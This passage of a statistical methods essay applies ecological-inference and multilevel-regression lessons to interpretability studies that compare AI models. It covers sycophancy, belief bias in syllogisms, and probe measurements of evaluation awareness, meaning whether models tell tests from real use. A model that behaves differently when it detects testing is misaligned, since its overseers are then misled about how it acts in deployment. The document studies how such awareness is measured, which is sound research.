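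Their main example is the 1982 primary for sheriff, in which Feliciano was the leading Hispanic candidate. The fitted line put the share of registered voters who voted for Feliciano at 7.4% in a precinct with no Hispanic registrants and 18.4% in one where every registrant was Hispanic. In a precinct with 50 Hispanic registrants and 450 others, Goodman's regression attributes 9.2 of Feliciano's votes to Hispanic registrants and 33.3 to the others. A version of the neighbourhood model that uses the same line attributes 4.25 to Hispanic registrants and 38.25 to the others. Both splits add up to 42.5, against an actual total of 40, so we cannot use the vote total to determine which split is right.

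Freedman and colleagues could check the methods on party registration, where records show who belongs to which party:

| | Hispanic registrants who are Democrats | Other registrants who are Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 66.8% | 53.5% | 13.3 points |
| Goodman's regression | 80.5% | 50.1% | 30.4 points |
| Neighbourhood model | 61.0% | 54.5% | 6.5 points |

Goodman's regression more than doubled the gap, and the neighbourhood model halved it. The regression's constancy assumption failed because Hispanic registrants were more Democratic in heavily Hispanic precincts. Their fitted Democratic share rose from 54% where there were few Hispanic registrants to about 90% where nearly everyone was Hispanic, and the regression attributed some of that rise to ethnicity. In one State Assembly race, it estimated that a candidate had the support of 231% of Hispanic voters.

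The truth fell between the two estimates. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can happen. It distinguishes the association between group membership and the outcome among people in the same place from the association between the place's make-up and the outcome among people of the same group. The neighbourhood model is right only if there is no association within places, and Goodman's regression only if members of a group are alike across places. If both associations have the same sign, which the paper calls contextual reinforcement, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

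They applied this to Covid-19 vaccination in American counties. Assuming reinforcement, they put the vaccination rate between 61% and 81% for Democrats and between 33% and 56% for Republicans. The resulting range for the difference between the parties was about two thirds narrower than the one from bounds alone, and it excluded zero. To support the assumption, they linked about a million individual health records to voter registration and found that both associations ran in the same direction. For AI, researchers could similarly measure a few open models prompt by prompt and use the results to judge which direction to assume for the closed ones.

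But lawyers in these studies want to know how Hispanic voters in the whole county voted, which is a pooled quantity, while a within-model claim is about each model separately. Under the neighbourhood model, if the four models in the table have equal numbers of prompts, the behaviour occurs on 40% of all prompts where the feature is active and 30% of those where it is inactive. The pooled data therefore show a ten-point gap, although the feature is unrelated to the behaviour within every model. An estimate from an ecological method can match this pooled gap exactly and still be wrong about what happens within a model.

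### King's method and the dispute over it

Gary King, a political scientist, combined the bounds with the regression. His basic method also estimates the rates inside each separate group, which is what a within-model claim needs. Applied to models, it works like this:

1. For each model, plot every pair (p₁, p₀) that fits its two averages. The accounting identity makes these a straight line segment, and its ends are the Duncan–Davis bounds. For the model with figures of 90% and 80%, the line runs from (78%, 100%) to (89%, 0).
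2. Assume that the true pairs for all the models come from one bell-shaped distribution over p₁ and p₀, cut off so that no rate goes outside 0 to 100%.
3. Find the centre, spread and correlation of that distribution that best account for the models' lines taken together.
4. For each model, look at the part of the distribution that lies along its own line. This gives a best estimate of the model's p₁ and p₀, with a margin of uncertainty.
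5. Average those estimates, weighting each model by its number of active or inactive prompts, to get overall rates.

King likened the problem in step 3 to tomography, in which a scanner reconstructs a cross-section of the body from many X-rays. We know only that each model's true values lie somewhere along its line, and the method searches for the region where the lines are most concentrated. Impossible estimates such as 231% can't occur, because every estimate stays on its own line. A model with tight bounds contributes more information than one with loose bounds, a difference that a plain regression doesn't take into account.

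The second step still contains Goodman's assumption, because drawing every model's pair from the same distribution means that p₁ and p₀ are not systematically related to how often the feature is active. Kuriwaki and McCartan prove that the basic version needs the same condition as Goodman's regression, and the four invented models show what happens when it fails. Their lines all cross at (60%, 10%), so the method would concentrate the distribution at that point. It would give the same answer as Goodman's regression, with almost no uncertainty, even if the feature were irrelevant in every model.

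King knew about this problem. He argued that Goodman and Freedman overlooked information in the bounds and in how the scatter of the points changes with X. He offered diagnostic checks and an extended version of his method in which the average rates can depend on X. He also tested the method on data with known answers, including voter registration by race in 275 Southern counties and poverty by sex in 3,187 small areas of South Carolina. He reported that the estimates were accurate, and robust even when the rates were strongly related to X. He did not promise accuracy in every case, since the individual information is missing with any method.

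The statistician David Freedman and three colleagues reviewed the book in 1998. In their review, reprinted as *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), they tested the method on data for which they knew the true values, and its estimates were far off. Goodman's regression gave similar results, and the neighbourhood model did better than either. They also found that King's diagnostics were unreliable, which is more damaging because users then cannot reliably tell when the method has failed.

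King (1999) replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* that the reviewers had misunderstood the earlier literature, his approach and their own analyses. He also complained that they had refused to give him or the journal's editor their data and software. Freedman and his colleagues answered in *Rejoinder to King* (2009) that King's method works on some datasets and fails on others, and that its diagnostics do not separate likely successes from likely failures. They argued that aggregate data generally cannot identify how subgroups behave.

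More recent evidence mostly supports Freedman on that last point. Kuriwaki and McCartan used North Carolina's public voter file, which records the race and party of about 5.1 million registrants in 2,465 precincts. In the file, 73.8% of Black and 19.5% of White registrants were Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated the gap at 72 points. The other methods they tried also exaggerated it, because Black registrants in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than those elsewhere. Adding information about each precinct's income, education, age, density and distance from a city reduced the error by six points.

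The errors can go in either direction, so a researcher can't correct them just by shrinking the estimate. In ballot records from 63 congressional districts, the methods tended to underestimate how many people voted for different parties for president and for the House. In those districts, voters in one-sided precincts were the least likely to split their vote.

Studies of AI models face an extra difficulty because they have a dozen data points, while the election studies have thousands. To estimate p₁, a researcher has to extend the line to a model whose feature is active on every prompt, which may be far from any real model. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which Goodman's regression was almost exactly right, then added one unusual precinct with a large minority population. The estimate moved more than 40 percentage points away from the truth, although the true overall rate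 had risen only from about 51% to 53%. King's method did slightly better but was still badly wrong.

### When the slopes agree

In 1978 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh showed that the slope across groups equals the slope across individuals if the group's average of X has no effect on the outcome once each individual's X is taken into account. Suppose the chance of the behaviour rises by b for each unit of the prompt's score, and by a further c for each unit of the model's average score. Averaging over prompts turns the prompt's score into the model's average as well, so the slope across models is b + c, while the slope within a model is b. The two are equal only if c is zero. Multilevel regressions estimate c as the contextual coefficient. In the table of four models, the "feature irrelevant" column has b = 0 and c = 0.5.

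"Effect" is meant loosely here, because c also absorbs anything else that differs between models and correlates with their average scores. Lichtman and Langbein, in *Ecological Regression Versus Homogeneous Units*, therefore treat the problem as one of omitted variables. Whether grouping causes bias then depends on how the groups were formed. If a correctly specified relationship holds among individuals, grouping them at random or by x leaves the slope unbiased, but grouping them by y biases it.

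Lu and colleagues' study of interference groups questions by x when it bins them. If the relationship is a straight line, binning should leave the slope about the same, even though it made the correlation much stronger. Grouping by model is different because one set of weights produces all of a model's answers. Those weights can affect the behaviour by many routes besides the feature, so we shouldn't expect c to be zero without evidence.

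Adding control variables can sometimes correct the slope. Lichtman and Langbein cite a reanalysis of Robinson's literacy data in which Eric Hanushek, John Jackson and John Kain added suitable controls to the regression across states. Their estimate of the difference in literacy between white and non-white people came very close to the one from individual data. Aggregate data can also give the better answer if the individual-level analysis omits something important and grouping introduces a bias in the opposite direction, because the two errors can partly or wholly cancel. But a researcher would need to know a good deal about both errors to rely on that.

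Firebaugh's rule is hard to apply when only per-model averages are available, which is when people most want it. Burstein (1978), in *Assessing Differences Between Grouped and Individual-Level Regression Coefficients*, found that the rule forecast the bias from grouping slightly more accurately than a rival approach did, but both need individual-level data to make the forecast. Someone with only two averages per model can argue that c is small but cannot measure it.

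Psychologists need stronger conditions because they want to know how one person changes over time. In 2004 Peter Molenaar argued that patterns of variation between people match the patterns within each person only if the process is ergodic. This requires that the same statistical process governs everyone and that its average and variability stay constant over time. People rarely meet either requirement. In 2018 Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus compared group and individual statistics in six sets of repeated measurements. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Group statistics can therefore make a prediction about one person look more precise than it is.

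An AI model with fixed weights easily meets the stability requirement, provided every prompt starts a fresh conversation. But two models with different long-run averages fail the requirement of a common process, so a study that correlates differences between models' averages violates Molenaar's conditions from the start. Firebaugh's rule is more lenient because it concerns only the slope. It allows models to differ in their average scores as long as the behaviour depends on the score in the same way in all of them.

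### Contexts have effects too

*Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) accepts Robinson's calculations but argues that the lesson generations of researchers drew from them, to use individual data and forget about groups, is also a fallacy. The 1930 census tables Robinson used were two pages away from figures showing that illiteracy rates for Black and white people varied enormously from state to state.

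Subramanian and colleagues analysed those figures alongside the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation, including in schools. According to Harvard Medical School's account of the study, illiteracy was higher among both Black and white people in states with such laws, and the difference was larger for Black people. Robinson's individual-level correlation is a single figure for the whole country, so it can't show these differences or how heavily the relationship between race and illiteracy depended on the law where a person lived.

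In the 1968 presidential election, a context effect was strong enough to reverse a slope. The segregationist George Wallace won more votes in North Carolina counties with larger Black populations. Yet in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they had voted for him. White voters in those counties supported Wallace more than white voters elsewhere did. In neighbouring South Carolina, the slope across counties had the opposite sign, so someone with data from only one of the two states could have concluded either that Black voters favoured Wallace or that they opposed him, depending on the state.

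For an AI model, a context effect would be a difference in behaviour that comes from the model or its setting as a whole and remains when we compare prompts with the same score. Training on approval ratings is a plausible source. It might make a model endorse errors more often whether or not the deference feature is active, as the Jim Crow laws raised illiteracy among both groups. It might also have a larger effect on prompts where the feature is active, so that the feature would matter more in some models than in others. Someone who compared prompts within a single model would miss the general increase, because the model's training is the same for every prompt.

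Not every difference between models is a contextual effect. Firebaugh shows in *Assessing Group Effects* that contextual effects are a special case of group effects and can't be larger than them. Here, the group effect is all of the difference between two models that remains after accounting for their scores on individual prompts. The contextual effect is the part of that difference that varies with a measured property of the model, such as its average score. Two models with the same average deference score can still differ in sycophancy for unrelated reasons, and that difference is part of the group effect but not the contextual effect.

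The analogy with neighbourhoods is also limited, because voters can know their neighbours, argue with them and react to how many of them there are. When prompts run in separate conversations, a model answering one prompt has no access to the other 199, so its average score over the whole set can't influence that answer directly. If the average helps to predict behaviour on prompts with equal scores, it must be a proxy for something else, such as a property of the weights or a system prompt that all the prompts share. A researcher can test the system prompt by running the same prompts with and without it. To test the weights, the researcher would have to compare versions of one model that differ only in the suspected part of their training.

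## Estimating within-model and between-model slopes in one regression

Firebaugh's rule turns on a coefficient, c, that nobody can estimate from two averages per model. Researchers who have the score and the behaviour for every prompt can estimate it, along with the slopes within and between models, by fitting one multilevel model. This is a regression for grouped data in which each group can have its own intercept or slope. For prompt i on model j:

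yᵢⱼ = α + β_W(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + β_B·x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

As before, y is the behaviour, x is the representation score and x̄ⱼ is model j's average score. The remaining terms are:

- β_W, the within-model slope. On a prompt whose score is one unit above the model's own average, the expected behaviour is β_W above that model's usual level.
- β_B, the between-model slope. A model whose average score is one unit higher shows β_B more of the behaviour on average.
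- uⱼ, the random intercept. It is the amount by which model j shows more or less of the behaviour than its average score predicts. The regression treats these amounts as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates how widely they spread.
- eᵢⱼ, whatever remains unexplained about a single answer.
- α, the expected behaviour of a model whose average score is zero.

Subtracting x̄ⱼ is called centring on the group mean. The centred scores average zero in every model, so differences between models' mean scores do not affect β_W.

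### The contextual effect

In the nine-point example, where the models' averages rise together but the points inside each model fall, β_W is −1 and β_B is +1. A regression that ignores which model each point came from gives a slope of 0.8, the same as the pooled correlation.

The difference β_B − β_W, which is 2 here, is the contextual effect, the c in Firebaugh's rule. It is the difference in behaviour, per unit of average score, between answers that have the same score but come from models with different averages. At a score of 4, model B's behaviour is 6, while model A's line, extended to that score, gives 0. The models' average scores differ by 3, so the gap of 6 is 2 per unit of average score.

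The economist Yair Mundlak used a slightly different equation in 1978. He kept the raw scores and added the group averages as a further variable, in order, as *A New View on Panel Econometrics* (2015) explains, to remove a bias from the usual regression:

yᵢⱼ = α + β_W·xᵢⱼ + (β_B − β_W)·x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Both versions fit the data equally well. In Mundlak's version, the coefficient on x̄ⱼ is the contextual effect, so an ordinary significance test on it shows whether the two slopes differ. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, recommend starting every analysis of grouped data from one version or the other. If the slopes are equal, a researcher can estimate a single slope more precisely by using both kinds of variation.

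They also warn against reading "effect" in these names as causal. β_W is evidence about the within-model claim and β_B about the prediction claim, and neither claim is causal.

### Leaving the score uncentred

Many researchers include a random intercept but enter the raw score as a single variable:

yᵢⱼ = α + β·xᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

It is tempting to think that uⱼ takes care of the differences between models and leaves β to describe what happens inside them. But the raw score still contains differences between models, and β is a mixture of the two slopes:

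β = (1 − ψ)·β_W + ψ·β_B

Sanders and Konold (2023), in *X Matters Too*, give the weight ψ, which Scott and Holt derived in 1982. Let η² be the share of the score's variance that lies between models, m the number of prompts per model, and ρ the share of the unexplained variation in behaviour that lies between models. Then

ψ = η²(1 − ρ) / [(1 − ρ) + mρ(1 − η²)]

If ρ is zero, ψ equals η² and β is the pooled slope. As ρ or m grows, ψ shrinks and β moves towards the within-model slope. The table shows this effect for slopes of −1 and +1 and an η² of 0.9, as in the nine-point example, but with noise added to the behaviour.

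| Unexplained variation that lies between models (ρ) | β with 3 prompts per model | β with 200 prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.74 | −0.44 |
| 50% | 0.38 | −0.91 |
| 90% | −0.51 | −0.99 |

The within-model and between-model relationships each stay the same across all cells of this table. A reader who sees only β cannot tell which of the two relationships it mostly reflects.

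Sometimes the mixture does little harm. In *Centering Predictor Variables in Cross-Sectional Multilevel Models*, Enders and Tofighi (2007) created artificial data on working hours and well-being for 300 workgroups of 40 employees. The slope was −0.29 within groups and −0.61 between them. The uncentred regression gave −0.31, so the between-group slope had a weight of a few per cent. The formula predicts a weight of about this size for groups of 40 with large unexplained differences between them. In a study with half a dozen observations per model, the between-model slope can have a much larger weight.

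Researchers also use "centring" to mean subtracting the overall average from every score. This does not solve the problem, because it shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between models unchanged.

### Whether the relationship holds in every model

Like the within-model correlation, β_W is a single figure for all the models, so it can hide slopes of opposite sign. To see whether the slopes differ between models, researchers replace β_W with β_W + wⱼ, where wⱼ is the amount by which model j's slope differs from the average. These wⱼ are called random slopes, and the regression estimates their spread, as it does for the intercepts.

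In Enders and Tofighi's data, the slopes had an average of −0.29 and a variance of about 0.025, or a standard deviation of 0.16. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 3% of the workgroups have a positive slope. With a standard deviation of 0.4, nearly a quarter would. Enders and Tofighi add that without centring on the group mean, the estimated spread of the slopes tends to be too small.

When slopes vary between models, leaving out random slopes also makes the standard error of the average slope too small, as Bell and colleagues found in simulations. The regression then treats all 2,400 answers as evidence about one common slope, although the data contain only twelve models' slopes.

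### Conditions, prompts and noisy averages

The full sycophancy study also has four system prompts, so a score can be high because of the model, the system prompt or the individual user message. The score therefore splits into three parts: the model's overall average, how far above or below that its average under one system prompt is, and how far above or below the system-prompt average a single answer is. Each part gets its own slope. The second slope shows whether a model endorses more errors under the system prompts that raise its deference score. Bell and colleagues describe the same structure in repeated international surveys, where people belong to a country in a particular year and those country-years belong to countries.

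All twelve models receive the same four system prompts, and a prompt might raise both deference and sycophancy in every model through separate mechanisms. Giving each prompt its own constant in the regression removes these shared shifts. Four prompts are too few to treat as random draws from a wider population.

Every model also answers the same 200 user messages, so each answer belongs to both a model and a message. Statisticians call such groupings crossed. The regression therefore includes a second random intercept, vᵢ, for how strongly message i tends to draw out the behaviour across models. Omitting it treats twelve models' answers to one provocative message as independent. The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language studies in 1973 for a similar mistake, testing a few words and drawing conclusions about words in general.

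However, adding vᵢ does not centre anything. After a researcher subtracts each model's average, some messages still have higher scores than others in every model, and β_W combines these differences with any variation specific to one model and one message. To separate the two, the researcher would also have to subtract each message's average.

The model averages are estimates if the 200 messages stand for a larger population of messages. Sanders and Konold note that slopes on group averages are less reliable when groups are small. Some of the spread in x̄ⱼ then comes from variation between messages, which has slope β_W, so the estimated between-model slope moves towards the within-model one. If the true slopes are +1 between models and −1 within them, and lasting differences between models make up 5% of the variance in the score, the expected slope across the averages is about −0.3 with ten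 messages per model, which has the wrong sign. With 200, it is about +0.8. The distortion disappears if the claim concerns only the messages used, because their averages are then exact.

### Validity and plausibility in ten models

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) use an uncentred regression of this kind to connect a representation with the content effect, psychologists' term for the influence of belief on logical judgement. People tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, "some dogs are canines" is true, but it does not follow from the premises that no dogs are cats and no canines are cats. Language models also show this effect.

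The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) covering all 64 types of premise pair. Half had true conclusions and half had false ones, and some in each half were logically valid. Ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families judged whether each argument was valid. The content effect is the average of two gaps in accuracy:

- on valid arguments, accuracy when the conclusion is plausible minus accuracy when it is implausible;
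- on invalid arguments, accuracy when the conclusion is implausible minus accuracy when it is plausible.

Qwen2.5-32B, answering immediately, got 100% of valid arguments right when the conclusion was plausible and 61% when it was implausible. It got 98% of invalid arguments right when the conclusion was implausible and 68% when it was plausible. The gaps are 39 and 31 points, which gives a content effect of 0.348.

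Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity direction from the activations at the last token before the verdict, as the difference between the average activations for arguments the model called valid and for those it called invalid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements true or false. Their representational score is the cosine between the two directions, averaged over the layers where steering with either one reversed more than 75% of the answers in its own task. In the two models they discuss most, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity direction's cosines with directions for harmlessness and for whether one word names a broader category than another were much closer to zero, between −0.17 and 0.13.

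Each model did the task in two styles, answering immediately or reasoning step by step first, with three wordings of the prompt for each. This makes 60 combinations of model and prompt. The researchers dropped three of the step-by-step ones, two for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Qwen3-4B, because the models mostly answered without reasoning. To the remaining 57 they fitted

content effect = constant + prompting style + similarity + random intercept for each model

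The coefficient on similarity was 0.557 (p = 0.017), with a 95% interval from 0.100 to 1.014. A cosine similarity 0.1 higher is therefore associated with a content effect about 0.06 higher, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.10. At the same similarity, the estimated content effect was 0.188 higher when models answered immediately than when they reasoned step by step. The random intercepts had a variance of 0.001.

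### What the coefficient of 0.557 describes

Bertolazzi and colleagues say that similarity predicts the size of content effects across models. But they entered similarity uncentred, so their estimate of 0.557 mixes the slope across the ten models with the slope across prompts within each model.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much weight each slope gets. The standard error of the prompting-style coefficient implies that the unexplained part of a single observation has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The intercept variance of 0.001 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03. With these values and six observations per model, the between-model slope gets about a quarter of the weight if half the variation in similarity, after allowing for prompting style, is between models. It gets about three quarters if 90% of that variation is between models. Bertolazzi and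 colleagues don't report this share, but their data are public, so anyone could replace similarity with its within-model and between-model parts and see which slope is positive.

Prompting style is also uncentred. *Centering categorical predictors* (Yaremych et al., 2021) shows that uncentred categorical predictors mix within-model and between-model slopes just as continuous ones do. This matters little here, because eight of the ten models have three observations in each style and so have the same mix of styles.

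The cosine between a model's two directions is not defined for a single argument, so even the within-model slope would describe differences across wordings and styles. It could show that a model becomes more biased under a wording that brings the two directions closer together.

The intercepts describe how biased each model is once similarity and style are accounted for, not whether the slopes agree. Their small variance therefore doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that the relationships were largely consistent across models. Testing that would require random slopes, which the regression doesn't include. In the paper's results, the effect of prompting style varied widely between models. Averaged over three wordings, step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect from 0.376 to 0.060 in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 0.079 to 0.063 in Qwen3-32B. The regression fits the same reduction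 of 0.188 to both. If the slopes for similarity vary comparably, the p-value of 0.017 is too small, and with only ten models it may be too small anyway.

The intercept variance is also not negligible relative to the spread of the data. With step-by-step reasoning, the ten models' content effects on the main prompt range from −0.006 to 0.147, so a typical difference of 0.03 is about a fifth of the range.

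### Less bias at the same similarity

Step-by-step reasoning gives the clearest test of the explanation. It significantly reduced the content effect across the models (p < 0.01), from 0.063–0.418 on the main prompt to the range just mentioned, but did not significantly change the similarity of the two directions (p = 0.625).

That second result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of cosines as coming from unrelated models, although they came from the same ten. Comparing each model with itself would be more sensitive, for the same reason that centring is. Still, a small undetected change in similarity would not be enough to reduce the content effect by 0.188. By the regression's slope, similarity would have to fall by 0.188/0.557, or about 0.34. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosines under both styles lie within 0.16 of one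 another.

So the largest change in bias within these models had some other cause. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not explain it. They recorded activations only at the token before the verdict, and suggest looking at activations throughout the reasoning. The alignment of the two directions could still matter when a model answers immediately. The regression cannot show whether alignment matters less after reasoning, because it fits one slope to both immediate answers and answers after reasoning.

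### Steering with the two directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues also intervened on the activations. While a model judged validity, they added or subtracted its plausibility direction, choosing the sign that opposed the model's original answer, and counted how many answers changed. They did the same with the validity direction while the model judged plausibility. In nine of the ten models, intervening in at least one layer reversed more than 75% of answers. In Qwen3-4B, it reversed about 50%.

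In each model, moving the activations along the plausibility direction can change verdicts on validity. The regression could not provide this evidence about single models. But the effect results partly from the similarity already measured between the two directions. A vector at a cosine of 0.55 to the validity direction has just over half its length along that direction, so adding it also pushes the model towards answering "valid".

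Cross-steering also worked after step-by-step reasoning, when Qwen3-14B's content effect was only 0.014. The intervention can therefore work on a model that shows almost no bias on ordinary prompts. The researchers point out that Qwen3-14B, the less biased of their two main models, has fewer layers where the steering carries over from one task to the other, but this between-model comparison includes only two models.

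In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the bias. They averaged the activations over the whole validity task, subtracted the average over the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity.

| | Content effect before | Content effect after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.072 | 81.6% | 82.2% |
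| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.043 | 86.5% | 96.7% |

A model that called every argument valid would have a content effect of zero, but these models did not do that, because their accuracy did not fall. (The 96.7% for Qwen3-14B may be a copying error, since the paper's main table gives the same accuracy for this model with step-by-step reasoning.) The researchers chose the multiplier by trying five values on these two models, and chose each model's layer to lower the content effect without losing much accuracy. Because they picked these settings by their results, the settings would probably do somewhat worse on new arguments.

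Bertolazzi and colleagues count this success as further support for their account. It shows that changing the activations can reduce the bias. But the vector they added captures the difference between two tasks, and it might work by making the model treat the question more firmly as one about validity. Nobody tested the relationship in the regression directly by changing the angle between the two directions and then measuring the bias.

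### Shares of variance by model and by item

In a much larger dataset, a small variance between models again does not mean that the models behave consistently. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, studied whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts in a conversation shifts a model's next verdict. Twelve models judged 63 items, such as pieces of code and forum comments, with and without such a history. Temkit computed the shift for each combination of model, item and type of history, and fitted a regression with crossed random intercepts for models and items. Models accounted for 2.6% of the variance in the shifts and items for 6.6%.

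The item share affects how much evidence the measurements provide. Temkit estimates that its 8,387 measured shifts, about 133 for each item, carry as much information as roughly 870 independent ones. An interpretability study that runs the same 200 prompts on every model also has measurements that are not independent, and reporting the item share would let readers see how much this reduces the evidence.

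The shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across cases, so the models' 2.6% share of the variance means that their average shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.05. The average shift over all models was only 0.054 in size, so it is unsurprising that one model, Qwen3 4B, shifted significantly in the opposite direction to the overall result. Whether a between-model share of variance is small enough to ignore depends on the size of the effect under study. Temkit measured only behaviour, so these shares can't show whether a representation score would have the same slope in every model.

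Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoids the problem by analysing each model separately. Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence in an answer is more closely related to the answer being correct or to the model later standing by it when allowed to abstain. Four models answered two sets of questions, giving eight analyses. When the models chose from a scale of labelled confidence levels, the later decision accounted for 11% to 48% of the variance in confidence after allowing for correctness, while correctness accounted for at most 5% after allowing for the decision.

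These are shares of the variation within one model, so differences between models cannot contribute to them. The range from 11% to 48% also shows how much the result varies across models and question sets, which Bertolazzi and colleagues' single coefficient does not. But separate analyses need many observations per model, and Bertolazzi and colleagues had at most six. Separate analyses also don't compare models with each other, so Kumaran's eight results do not show whether models that generally state more confidence also abstain less.

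## Whether a representation's magnitude can be compared across models

Kumaran analysed each model separately, so the models' numbers did not need to be in the same units, but units matter a great deal in a between-model correlation. Multiplying all of one model's deference scores by ten doesn't change the correlation within that model. It does move that model's point on a plot of the twelve models' averages, which can reverse the correlation across models.

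### Why 6.0 may mean different things

A raw projection grows with the length of the activation vector, which can differ greatly between models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) recorded activations about 85% of the way through the layers of four small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) and found that the models' median activation lengths differed by three orders of magnitude. If typical lengths are 10 in one model and 10,000 in another, a projection of 6.0 is more than half the typical length in the first and less than a thousandth of it in the second.

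Width matters too. Three of these models have 2,048 numbers per token and Gemma has 1,152. Cosines between random directions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for the wider models and 0.029 for Gemma. A cosine of 0.06 is therefore more surprising in the wider models. (Real activations often crowd into a narrow cone, which raises cosines further.)

Layers have no natural counterparts in models of different depth. Researchers often match them by relative depth, which assumes that layer 12 of 24 plays the same role as layer 18 of 36. Averaging over tokens weakens the signal from a concept that appears in only a few words, while using only the last token can miss it.

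A probe's output also depends on how researchers fitted it. With a weaker penalty on large weights, the same activations give more extreme probabilities. Calibration fixes part of this by adjusting the scores so that 90% of the texts scored 0.9 have the label. But a calibrated score describes how likely the label is, which is different from how strongly the concept is present.

### Common ways to rescale

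Researchers have several ways to put scores on a common scale, and each assumes something about the models.

| Rescaling | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Cosine: divide each projection by the length of that activation vector | Length carries no information about the concept |
| Divide by the model's typical activation length | An equally strong concept takes up the same fraction of the typical length in every model |
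| Subtract the average on reference texts and divide by the standard deviation | The reference texts evoke the concept equally, and vary in it equally, in every model |
| Use the percentile among reference texts | As above, and only the order of the scores matters |
| Measure how well the score separates two sets of labelled texts | Separation is a good stand-in for strength |

One argument for dividing by length is that most current language models rescale the residual stream in a similar way before each component processes it, so components respond mainly to relative size. But each model also multiplies the result by learned weights, which differ between models.

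Dividing each model's activations by their typical length does not guarantee that features end up on the same scale across models. Ognev and colleagues measured how much each of four models contributed to a combined set of feature activations. With raw activations, Gemma contributed 93%. After they divided each model's activations by their typical length, Gemma contributed 7%, Qwen 24%, Llama 40% and OLMo 30%.

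If the reference texts are the study's own prompts, using them is the same as centring on the group mean, which leaves no between-model correlation to compute.

### The same problem in brain scans

Neuroscientists face this choice when they compare people. *Assessing inter-individual differences with task-related functional neuroimaging* (Lebreton et al., 2019) considers two hypotheses about the blood-oxygen signal that brain scanners record. Under the first, the signal rises by the same amount per unit of a behavioural variable in everyone. Under the second, each brain fits the variable into a similar range of signal. The paper shows mathematically that the two hypotheses lead to opposite correlations between brain and behaviour across people.

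Suppose two people rate snacks, and one person's ratings have a spread of 2 and the other's a spread of 10. One hypothesis is that the brain signal rises by the same amount per rating point in both people, say 1. A second is that both brains use the same signal range, so the signal rises by 0.5 per point in the first person and 0.1 in the second. Across many such people, a researcher who correlates the rise per point with the spread of ratings will find no correlation under the first hypothesis and a negative one under the second. If the researcher standardises each person's ratings first, the correlation will be positive under the first hypothesis and absent under the second.

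In four brain-imaging studies, Lebreton and colleagues found that the second hypothesis better fitted how the prefrontal cortex represents value. They recommend testing how the signal scales before studying differences between people. A researcher could similarly check whether AI models whose deference scores vary more across prompts also vary more in behaviour. If they do not, a unit of score probably means something different in each model.

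### One concept, 36 framings

Research on evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model distinguishes being tested from being used, shows how much these choices matter. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. In each layer, they built a direction from prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then scored 400 new texts by their projection onto it.

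They summarised each model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so they used the distance from 0.5 at the layer where it was largest. This removes the score's units. They found that the distance rises with model size, but it also depends on formatting. For GPT-OSS-20B, the default chat template gave a much larger distance than two alternatives.

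*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models on the same 400 texts and found no common trend. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked whether the wording used to build the direction could explain such disagreements. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as real use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical to the byte. Noël built a direction from each pair in each of four Qwen2.5 models and scored the same 400 texts with all of them.

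The three pairs below use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is monitoring it. They differ only in the real-use framing.

| Framing for real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A routine request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
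| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A researcher who picked one pair in good faith could have reported that evaluation awareness increases with model size, decreases with it or is unrelated to it.

That range alone proves little, because four points can give almost any correlation. If two normally distributed variables are unrelated, a correlation computed from four observations is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1. About a fifth of such correlations have an absolute value of at least 0.8, which is close to the share among Noël's correlations (seven of 36).

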